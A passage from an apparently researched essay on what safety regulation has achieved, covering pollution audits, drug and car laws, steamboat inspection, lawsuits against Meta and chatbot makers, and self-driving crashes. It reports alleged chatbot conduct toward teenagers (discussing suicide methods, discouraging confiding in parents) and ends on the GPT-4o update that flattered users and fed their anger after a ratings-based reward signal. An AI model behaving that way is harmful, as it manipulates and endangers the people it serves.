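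The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine because the same factories had broken the rules before.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories got them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could take a higher fee and still file false reports if nobody checked them. Back-checks would be a weak incentive if auditors still relied on factories to rehire them, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, since auditors under the new arrangement reported noticeably more pollution as soon as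 the bonus began, while reported pollution at the other factories stayed flat.

This is the strongest experimental evidence here that changing who pays an inspector can reduce harm. It also fits the leniency of New York's garages towards the drivers who paid them. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 a factory and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The auditors also had legal limits and standard instruments, which matters for proposals to audit AI developers.

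Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns the auditors, so that neither they nor officials can influence the choice.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules call for auditors to be assigned at random, but they also allow project owners to commission audits, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Enforcement may be a bigger obstacle. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, and that the boards often rely on other authorities to close a factory. Honest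 audits may achieve less under such boards than they did in Gujarat, where the factories that cleaned up were the ones facing severe penalties.

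## What safety regulation changed, and what it cost

Researchers have tested few safety laws in randomised trials like the one of Gujarat's pollution audits. Legislatures usually pass such laws after a disaster and apply them to a whole country at once, so researchers have to compare the years before with the years after. But risk may already have been falling, and because disasters are unusual, the years after one tend to be better even if the law does nothing.

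### Proof before sale

America's first federal drug law, passed in 1906, was mostly about labels. Lindsey (2026) explains in the law review note *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* that a company had to list its ingredients truthfully but did not have to show that the product was safe. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the law did not forbid false claims about what a medicine could cure.

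In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", a word reserved for mixtures containing alcohol. Javorsky writes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that basic tests would have revealed the poison. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the FDA up to 180 days to refuse.

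The best-known test of the 1938 law came in 1960, when Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer in her first month, received an application to sell thalidomide in America. A German company had sold the drug since 1957 as a sleeping pill and a treatment for morning sickness. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was inadequate and withheld approval despite dozens of visits from the applicant. By 1961 European doctors were reporting severe birth defects. The drug harmed at least 10,000 children, many of whom were born without arms or legs.

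Thalidomide is one of the clearest cases of pre-market approval preventing a disaster, because the harm in countries that allowed the drug shows what Kelsey's refusal avoided. But her power to refuse came from the 1938 law, and the amendments Congress passed in 1962 mainly addressed a different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide.

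The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and removed the 180-day limit on reviews. They also gave the FDA control over trials on people. That last change did respond to thalidomide, which some American doctors had received for experimental use.

### Fewer new drugs

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active chemical a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole drop. But the number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before they passed. Measured from 27, the loss is about 11 drugs a year instead of 25.

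To deal with this, Peltzman built a model that predicted new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. Fitted to the years 1948 to 1962, the model accounted for the slump, and when projected forward it predicted a recovery to about 41 new drugs a year. He also compared America with Britain, and found that America introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. This comparison is more persuasive than the model, because a general shortage of good ideas should have affected both countries, while the model rests on 15 yearly figures.

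Losing new drugs would do little harm if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they would have stopped prescribing many new drugs after trying them, and on the whole they did not. Hospitals, whose purchasing committees had more expertise, bought the pre-1962 drugs slowly at first but caught up within four years. The American Medical Association's drug reviews fit his case less well. Reading them deliberately harshly, Peltzman classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as doubtful, and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share of doubtful drugs fell by about half, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the drop.

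Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and about $50 million more because established drugs faced less competition. They saved at most $150 million by avoiding useless drugs, and probably less than half of that. The net loss was like a tax of 5% to 10% on all the medicine Americans bought.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins responded in the same journal two years later with *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), and people have argued about the calculation since. The calculation's weakest step is the assumption that doctors learn from experience. A doctor who prescribes a useless drug for an illness that usually clears up will see most patients recover, which is the reason for requiring controlled trials.

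Peltzman also left out new combinations of old drugs, which were far more numerous than new chemicals. The FDA had outside scientists review the products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged about three in ten ineffective, many of them combinations. So the amendments probably stopped more waste than he thought. His finding that fewer new drugs appeared is much harder to dismiss, and some of the missing drugs would presumably have saved lives.

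The 1962 amendments cannot be the only reason drug research has become less productive. Javorsky, who favours this kind of regulation, notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. The decline began before the amendments passed, although she thinks regulators' growing caution is one of its causes.

### Speeding the regulator up

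In 1992, complaints about slow reviews led Congress to have drug companies pay fees to the FDA. In return, the agency would use the money to hire more reviewers and would meet deadlines. It had six months to review the most important drugs and 12 months for the rest. The 12-month deadline fell to ten months in 1997.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later left the market or received the most severe kind of warning, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would change the result substantially.

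*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined approvals back to 1950 to see how deadlines had changed their timing. Under a six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no similar jump before the deadlines were introduced. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a severe new warning and nearly seven times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons.

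The timing result is solid, but the safety result is disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the data, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and found no reliable link between approval close to the deadline and later safety problems. A later study of more than 200 drugs by FDA officials, reported by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, found no link either. But the FDA has an interest in the answer, and only 11 of those drugs were withdrawn and 30 received severe warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

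Regulators may hurry even when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that nearly 19% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. American and European data linked the December drugs to more reports of harm. Cohen and colleagues suggest that staff want to finish pending work before the new year. Because they could measure the drugs' harms but not their benefits, they add that hasty approval could still benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

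### Ralph Nader and the 1966 law

Carmakers and safety campaigns had long blamed road deaths mainly on bad driving. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers deserved more of the blame. Much of the injury in a crash comes from what he called the second collision, when the people inside hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. Manufacturers design those parts, so they can reduce injuries even though drivers will always make mistakes. Nader wrote that engineers knew how to make the second collision survivable, but companies spent their money on styling.

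General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader's life, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. That September Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects. Nader's general argument has held up better than his most famous example, the Chevrolet Corvair. He devoted his first chapter to the car, which he said went out of control in turns, but federal tests in 1972 found that it handled about as well as similar cars of its time.

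American road deaths fell from 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to 1.1 in 2012. How much of that decline the law caused depends on what would have happened without it. The rate had already been falling over the long term, from about 9.4 in 1946 to a low of 4.9 in 1961, but it rose in the years just before the law. The table projects the rate to 2012 under three assumptions.

| Without the law, the death rate would have | Rate expected in 2012 | Apparent effect of the law in 2012 |
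|---|---|---|
| Stayed at its 1966 level | 5.5 | 129,000 fewer deaths |
| Kept falling at its average pace for 1946–66 | 1.6 | 14,000 fewer deaths |
| Kept falling at its average pace for 1946–61 | 0.6 | 17,000 more deaths |

The first assumption is too generous to the law, since roads and emergency medicine would have improved anyway. The third may be too harsh, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Moving the end of the "before" period by only five years changes the law's estimated effect from thousands of lives saved to thousands of additional deaths.

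### Did drivers cancel the gains?

In his 1975 paper "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation", Peltzman argued that people will drive faster in safer cars because doing so is less dangerous for them. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman projected the pre-1966 pattern forward, as he had done with drugs, and concluded that the law had not reduced deaths. His yearly figures suggested that fewer car occupants were dying but more pedestrians were. If so, the law had created an *externality*, because pedestrians bore some of the extra risk and gained nothing from devices such as padded dashboards.

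The idea is sensible, and most people can remember driving more carefully because a car felt unsafe, but its importance depends on the size of the effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham found some sign of it in 1984, but concluded that safety devices protected people far more than riskier driving harmed them. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that began requiring people to wear seat belts at different times, which is a better test than a single national trend. They found that belts saved lives, though considerably fewer than the government assumed, and saw no significant sign that belted drivers became more reckless.

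The best-known figure in this debate is NHTSA's estimate that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. The full report, *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (Kahane, 2015), reviews 26 federal standards.

The agency's method starts with the deaths in real crashes. Suppose belts cut the risk of death by 45%. If 55 people died while wearing them, then 100 would have died without them, so belts saved 45. This avoids the problem of trends because it doesn't compare one year with another. But it assumes that people would have had the same crashes in less safe cars, which Peltzman denied. It also depends on the agency's estimate of how much belts reduce the risk of death, which Cohen and Einav's results suggest is too high.

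The count also includes lives saved by safety technology whether or not a law required it. It begins in 1960, six years before Congress acted, when a few people already used lap belts. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, more than half, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Federal rules put belts in every car, but most Americans left them unfastened until states began to require their use in the 1980s. By 2012, 86% wore them.

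Even so, the law's benefits probably far exceeded its costs. NHTSA estimated that the required features added about $840 to the cost of a 2001 car, and that the country was spending roughly half a million dollars for each life saved. Officials now value a life at $13 million or more, so the features would be worth buying even if the estimate of lives saved were several times too high.

### Steamboats and the need for inspectors

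A rule also needs someone competent to enforce it. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a law that July requiring inspections. According to Lindsey, it achieved little because it required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe without defining "safe", and because local judges who knew nothing about boilers appointed the inspectors. Most people who did know about boilers were disqualified from the job because they had money in the business.

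In July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson while racing a rival, with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats aboard. At least 70 people died. Thirty-three days later Congress passed a much more detailed law that required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Lindsey accepts that the law made the industry safer, but local officials still inspected the boats, and some tolerated dangerous ones. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people. The 1871 law set up a national Steamboat Inspection Service, with uniform qualifications for inspectors and power to limit passenger numbers.

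Lindsey concludes that the laws worked properly only once they combined technical detail with expert inspectors and central oversight. The sequence of events fits this conclusion, but a decline in steamboat travel could also explain it, because railways were taking the passengers in the same years. The new service also did not end the problem. In 1904 its inspectors passed the *General Slocum*, a New York excursion steamer. Weeks later the ship caught fire with rotten life jackets aboard, and about 1,000 people died.

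### The man with the red flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the usual example of a safety law that did more harm than good. Any self-propelled vehicle on a public road needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Parliament had some reason to worry, because steam engines weighing up to 14 tons had already been involved in fatal accidents on narrow lanes. But the law also applied to the light petrol cars that arrived 20 years later. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878 but kept the low speed limits until 1896, when it raised the limit to 14 miles per hour.

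Many writers blame the Red Flag Acts for the loss of Britain's early lead in cars. Lindsey repeats the claim but explicitly doesn't try to prove it. Karl Benz built his first car in Germany in 1885, so the law held back petrol cars for only about ten of the roughly thirty years it was in force. Britain had become Europe's largest car producer by the 1930s, which suggests any damage was temporary. It's fair to say the law was badly designed and stayed in force too long, but nobody in this argument seems to have produced the evidence needed to show that it ended Britain's lead.

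Carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied for the 1865 law, which protected their business as well as the public. America's big meatpackers first opposed federal inspection, but supported it after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) put people off their products, provided that taxpayers paid for the inspectors. Some historians call this *regulatory capture*, since smaller rivals found it harder to meet the new rules, though the public still got inspected meat.

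### How often do regulators act on a false alarm?

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner of cases in which critics said governments had acted against a danger that did not exist. They examined 88 cases and judged only four to be false alarms. One was America's mass vaccination in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that caused cancer in rats through a process that does not occur in people. The other two concerned food irradiation and a disease of maize. In the remaining cases, either the danger was real, scientists had not settled the question, the government had never regulated, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

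The review is a useful warning about lists of regulatory blunders, which people tend to copy from one another without checking the cases. But Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had complained about, so their sample was also selected on the outcome, and nobody knows how many sound or mistaken rules critics never listed. The review therefore does not show that regulators are wrong only 4 times in 88. Sorting the cases also took judgement, and the agency that published the review favours precaution. Some of the unsettled cases may still prove to be false alarms.

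The definition of a false alarm is a bigger limitation. It requires the danger to be imaginary, but governments can also overreact to real dangers. The Red Flag Acts would not count, because the steam engines of 1865 did kill people. A drug law that kept out some useless medicines but more good ones would not count either, because the patients who might have benefited never learned what they had missed.

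## Court cases against social media and chatbot companies

No American regulator has to approve a social media app before its release, and for decades a federal law made the companies behind these apps hard to sue. But in March 2026, juries in two states found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over harm to young users. Most of the other states settled with the company that August. Several states have since brought similar claims against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

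### Suing over the design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. If a girl with an eating disorder watches hundreds of videos that praise starvation, her parents cannot make the platform pay for hosting them. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* explains that plaintiffs have therefore sued over features the company built itself, such as an endless feed or videos that play automatically. State governments also accuse Meta of lying about safety, a claim that concerns the company's own statements rather than users' content. The New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) describes the state's case as combining both kinds of claim.

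Design is hard to separate from content. A company can argue that an endless feed would hurt nobody if the posts in it were harmless, so any harm comes from what users posted. The plaintiffs' best answer is that one harmful video may do little damage to a girl who has to search for it, but much more if the app plays her fifty in a row.

Trial judges have let this argument go to juries despite Meta's efforts to stop them. In June 2026 a federal court refused to end the states' joint case before trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). In August an appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and declined to delay the trial, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026) reports. Appeals against the verdicts could still narrow what plaintiffs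 may sue over.

### Two verdicts in March

In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health. On 25 March the jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, which makes Meta's share $4.2 million. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta then appealed, and Google said that YouTube would too. The damages are small for companies of this size, but thousands of similar suits are waiting, and lawyers use early verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth.

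A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had decided that Meta broke New Mexico's consumer protection law. According to *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), the jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state used Meta's platforms but would have stayed away if the company had properly informed them of the risks. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. For comparison, about 180,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in an average month between 2018 and 2024. The jury did not estimate how many of the 75,000 were harmed.

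Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, the legal term for interference with the health or safety of a whole community. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had contributed to one and ordered it to pay another $567 million, including $420 million towards treating young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the payment to the cost of cleaning up pollution, because it funds five years of repair work instead of compensating victims or punishing Meta.

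Biedscheid also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restricted Meta's AI chatbots and required warnings on the platforms. According to PBS, these measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

### What Meta's researchers had found

Biedscheid relied heavily on Meta's internal papers, as Kessler had relied on the cigarette companies' papers. Some of the most damaging were these:

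| Date | What Meta's staff wrote |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications were "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who target children for sex, belonged to teenagers |
| May 2020 | Fewer notifications would mean fewer visits and less time spent; teenagers are especially drawn to reward and approval |
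| October 2020 | A feature that suggests people to connect with was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking contacts between adults and minors |
| August 2022 | 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use |

These documents vary in strength as evidence. The 80% figure comes from one employee's message in a chat, while the 2022 figure comes from a research presentation. "Behaviour associated with problematic use" is a looser category than addiction, and a doctor would not diagnose 18.3% of those teenagers with addiction on that basis.

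Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who ran a user-protection team at Meta until 2015 and advised Instagram from 2019 to 2021, also testified. He told the New Mexico jury that software built to match people with their interests would do the same for someone interested in little girls. At the states' later trial in California, according to the legal news site Mondaq, he said that safety was "not a meaningful priority" and that Meta's voluntary protections were "designed to fail". Meta disputes this. Béjar's inside knowledge ends in 2021, so his testimony is better evidence of how those protections began than of how they work now.

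Meta regularly published figures on how much content broke its rules, but Biedscheid found that they did not adequately inform the public. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, said the figures measured Meta's ability to detect problems, not what users experienced. The machine tests of "light" cigarettes had much the same weakness.

Another expert, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, testified that Meta could train its recommendation software to serve users' well-being or long-term satisfaction instead of mainly predicting what will hold their attention. A safer design is possible, as it was for the Pinto, but it would cost Meta advertising revenue whenever it led people to spend less time on the app. That loss is harder to estimate than the cost of a $5 fuel-tank bladder, and it continues for as long as Meta offers the product.

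Meta had these papers only because it paid people to study its users. National Law Review now advises technology companies to expect their safety studies to appear in lawsuits. A cautious lawyer might advise against doing the studies at all. Viscusi's mock-jury experiments pointed to this danger.

### Did the platforms cause the harm?

Meta responded to the verdicts by saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Biedscheid accepted much of this, listing genes, family, poverty, abuse and underfunded schools among the influences on New Mexico's young people. He also noted that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. But he still found Meta "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's young people, and ordered it to repair only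 its share of the damage.

The most specific estimate came from Zachary Ward, a health scientist who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students together with published research. Ward calculated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with any mental health problem. Both figures cover social media as a whole, so they do not measure Meta's share of the harm.

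They also depend partly on a survey taken at a single time. In that survey, students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than others to have symptoms of depression, but depression may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones. Ward could adjust only for other differences the survey had recorded. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies following teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut down in experiments feel better. But a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

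Even if Ward is right, his estimate would not be enough to win a case like Kaley's. If social media caused 21% of mental health problems, there is about a one in five chance that it caused the problem of a randomly chosen teenager who has one. A civil jury has to think the claim is more likely true than not. Kaley therefore needed evidence about her own life, though she could also argue that the apps had worsened a problem they did not start. People who sued Merck over Vioxx faced the same obstacle and mostly lost at trial. A state suing on behalf of everyone avoids this obstacle, because a fifth of the cases in a large population is many children.

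Causation is easier to trace in cases of sexual exploitation. If an app recommends a child's account to an adult who then contacts and blackmails that child, the company's records may show each step. A witness for New Mexico said that criminals mainly use Snapchat for this kind of blackmail, so Meta is not the only company involved.

### The settlement of August 2026

The states' joint trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August and lasted about a week. On 26 August, after more than two years of talks, the states and Meta filed a *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The states had alleged that Meta misled the public about the dangers of its platforms and illegally collected data on children under 13. Meta disputed this and maintained that it had acted lawfully, and no court made a finding on the allegations. Mondaq calls the deal an acknowledgment that Meta's voluntary tools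 were inadequate, but a company can settle without conceding anything. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement as fair and reasonable.

Press reports disagree about the size of the Meta settlement. The Alabama Attorney General puts the total at $17.1 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate $1 billion deal, which explains the often quoted figure of $18 billion. New Mexico already had its own judgment. Florida refused to join, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts", according to Daily Legal News (2026).

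About 70% of the money is guaranteed. The rest depends on Meta's rivals, as do some of the limits on users under 18, which only a parent can lift.

| | If rivals do not join | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment over ten years | About $12 billion | About $17.1 billion |
| Daily time limit | Two hours | One hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Whatever its rivals do, Meta must silence notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and get better at detecting children who lie about their age. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and may take concerns to the attorneys general. However, Mondaq reports that the auditor's recommendations do not bind Meta and that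 the audit reports are confidential.

The feed itself changes less, because the version designed to hold teenagers' attention remains the default, although they can choose one that is not personalised. The default feed still scrolls endlessly, with a prompt to pause every 15 minutes. WhatsApp is not covered, and Meta does not have to publish its internal documents, unlike the cigarette companies after 1998. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was on the witness list but never had to testify.

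The guaranteed payment is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. Meta's revenue from teenagers is a more useful comparison. In 2023, Amanda Raffoul and colleagues used survey and market data to estimate that Instagram had earned about $4 billion in one year from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. If that is roughly right, Meta could make the guaranteed payment and keep most of this revenue, so the time limits may do more than the payment to change its incentives. Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day of the deal, which gives no sign that investors expected the terms to damage the business.

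### Why the money depends on rivals

If a platform cuts teenagers off after two hours, they may move to TikTok, so a cautious company can fall behind its rivals, as in the racing models. Biedscheid had worried about this in New Mexico, writing that he must reduce the harm without making Meta's platforms "non-competitive".

The settlement deals with this by imposing its full requirements on Meta only once its competitors are under similar limits. EPIC, a privacy group, says the last 30% of the money becomes due only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments. Mondaq and National Law Review also list Snapchat among these competitors. Meta has published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt comparable measures.

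The arrangement does more to protect Meta than to persuade its rivals to join. A rival that stays out pays nothing and may pick up some of the teenagers whom Meta turns away. The states stand to gain about $5 billion if the rivals sign, which gives them a strong reason to keep suing those companies. Meta has mixed incentives, because every rival that joins removes a competitive disadvantage but also brings the larger payment and the one-hour limit closer. The basic two-hour limit applies whether or not rivals join, so the first company to settle still takes some risk of losing users.

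### Chatbots

A chatbot generates its own replies, so its maker cannot easily describe them as content that somebody else posted. Courts have not settled how far Section 230 applies, but the early cases depended on other questions.

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Character.AI argued that the constitutional protection of free speech covered what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let Garcia proceed with claims that the app was a defective product. The judge decided only that her allegations, if true, could support a case. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with her and with families in other states on undisclosed terms, so no jury weighed her evidence.

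*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, concerns Adam Raine, who killed himself that April at age 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing the model's release. OpenAI, relying on the same long record of conversations as the parents, replied in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

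Florida filed a chatbot suit in June 2026, and on 14 October eight other states separately sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot. These are claims in complaints, and OpenAI has had little time to contest them.

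OpenAI says that it has built in protections for teenagers, reminds people to take breaks and consults outside experts. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or other practical purposes, and that teenage users average less than 15 minutes a day. That average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the lawsuits are about unusual users. On Facebook, for example, the 1% of New Mexico teenagers who used it most spent at least 290 minutes a day there. OpenAI also wants rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company", which is close to what Meta asked for after it settled.

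Plaintiffs in chatbot cases can use a word-for-word record of what the product told a particular customer, which people suing cigarette companies never had. The record can show that a reply was dangerous, and perhaps that the company's safeguards failed, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in danger anyway, and some may have got help because ChatGPT suggested it. Researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who do not use ChatGPT to find out whether it makes them safer overall.

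## Evidence of commercial pressure at AI developers

Chat logs show what a chatbot told a user, but not how the company decided the chatbot was ready for release. Official investigators have examined this kind of decision at companies that build self-driving cars.

### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path with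 1.2 seconds left, too late to brake safely. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking and relied on a human operator to step in, but the operator was watching a television show on her phone.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the operator's inattention. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a car that drives itself. It attributed Uber's three failings to an "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, state officials had collected no safety information from the companies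 testing there. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in 18 months. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but in one an operator had to take over to avoid a head-on crash.

The evidence that Uber traded safety for money is mixed. In the autumn before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which removed the person most likely to notice an operator looking at a phone. But the NTSB blamed weak safety procedures, not a decision to save money. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

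The Cruise case is stronger evidence of concealment. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car struck her, did not detect her underneath, and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's report to NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, left out the dragging. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced that Cruise would pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. The department deferred prosecution partly because Cruise had promptly investigated itself and offered to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

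Cruise had a clear commercial reason to play down the 2023 crash. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* recounts that California had only recently let the company charge passengers, and that this permission depended on regulators' trust. The state then revoked Cruise's permit, which hurt the company far more than the $500,000 or the $1.5 million it paid NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

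### What outsiders can see of frontier developers

No one with the NTSB's powers has yet published an inquiry into commercial pressure at a frontier AI developer. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX and the lawyers who sued cigarette companies could read internal documents in bulk. For companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the public has a small number of documents from lawsuits, the accounts of people who left, a few outside reviews, and a great deal that the companies wrote about themselves. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI produced emails and testimony through discovery, but they were mostly about who should control the company. A record this thin could omit serious misconduct or make an ordinary disagreement look like a scandal.

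### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described one bad launch in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was what researchers call sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made one of its models more sycophantic. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers on several measures, called reward signals, and adjusting it to produce answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

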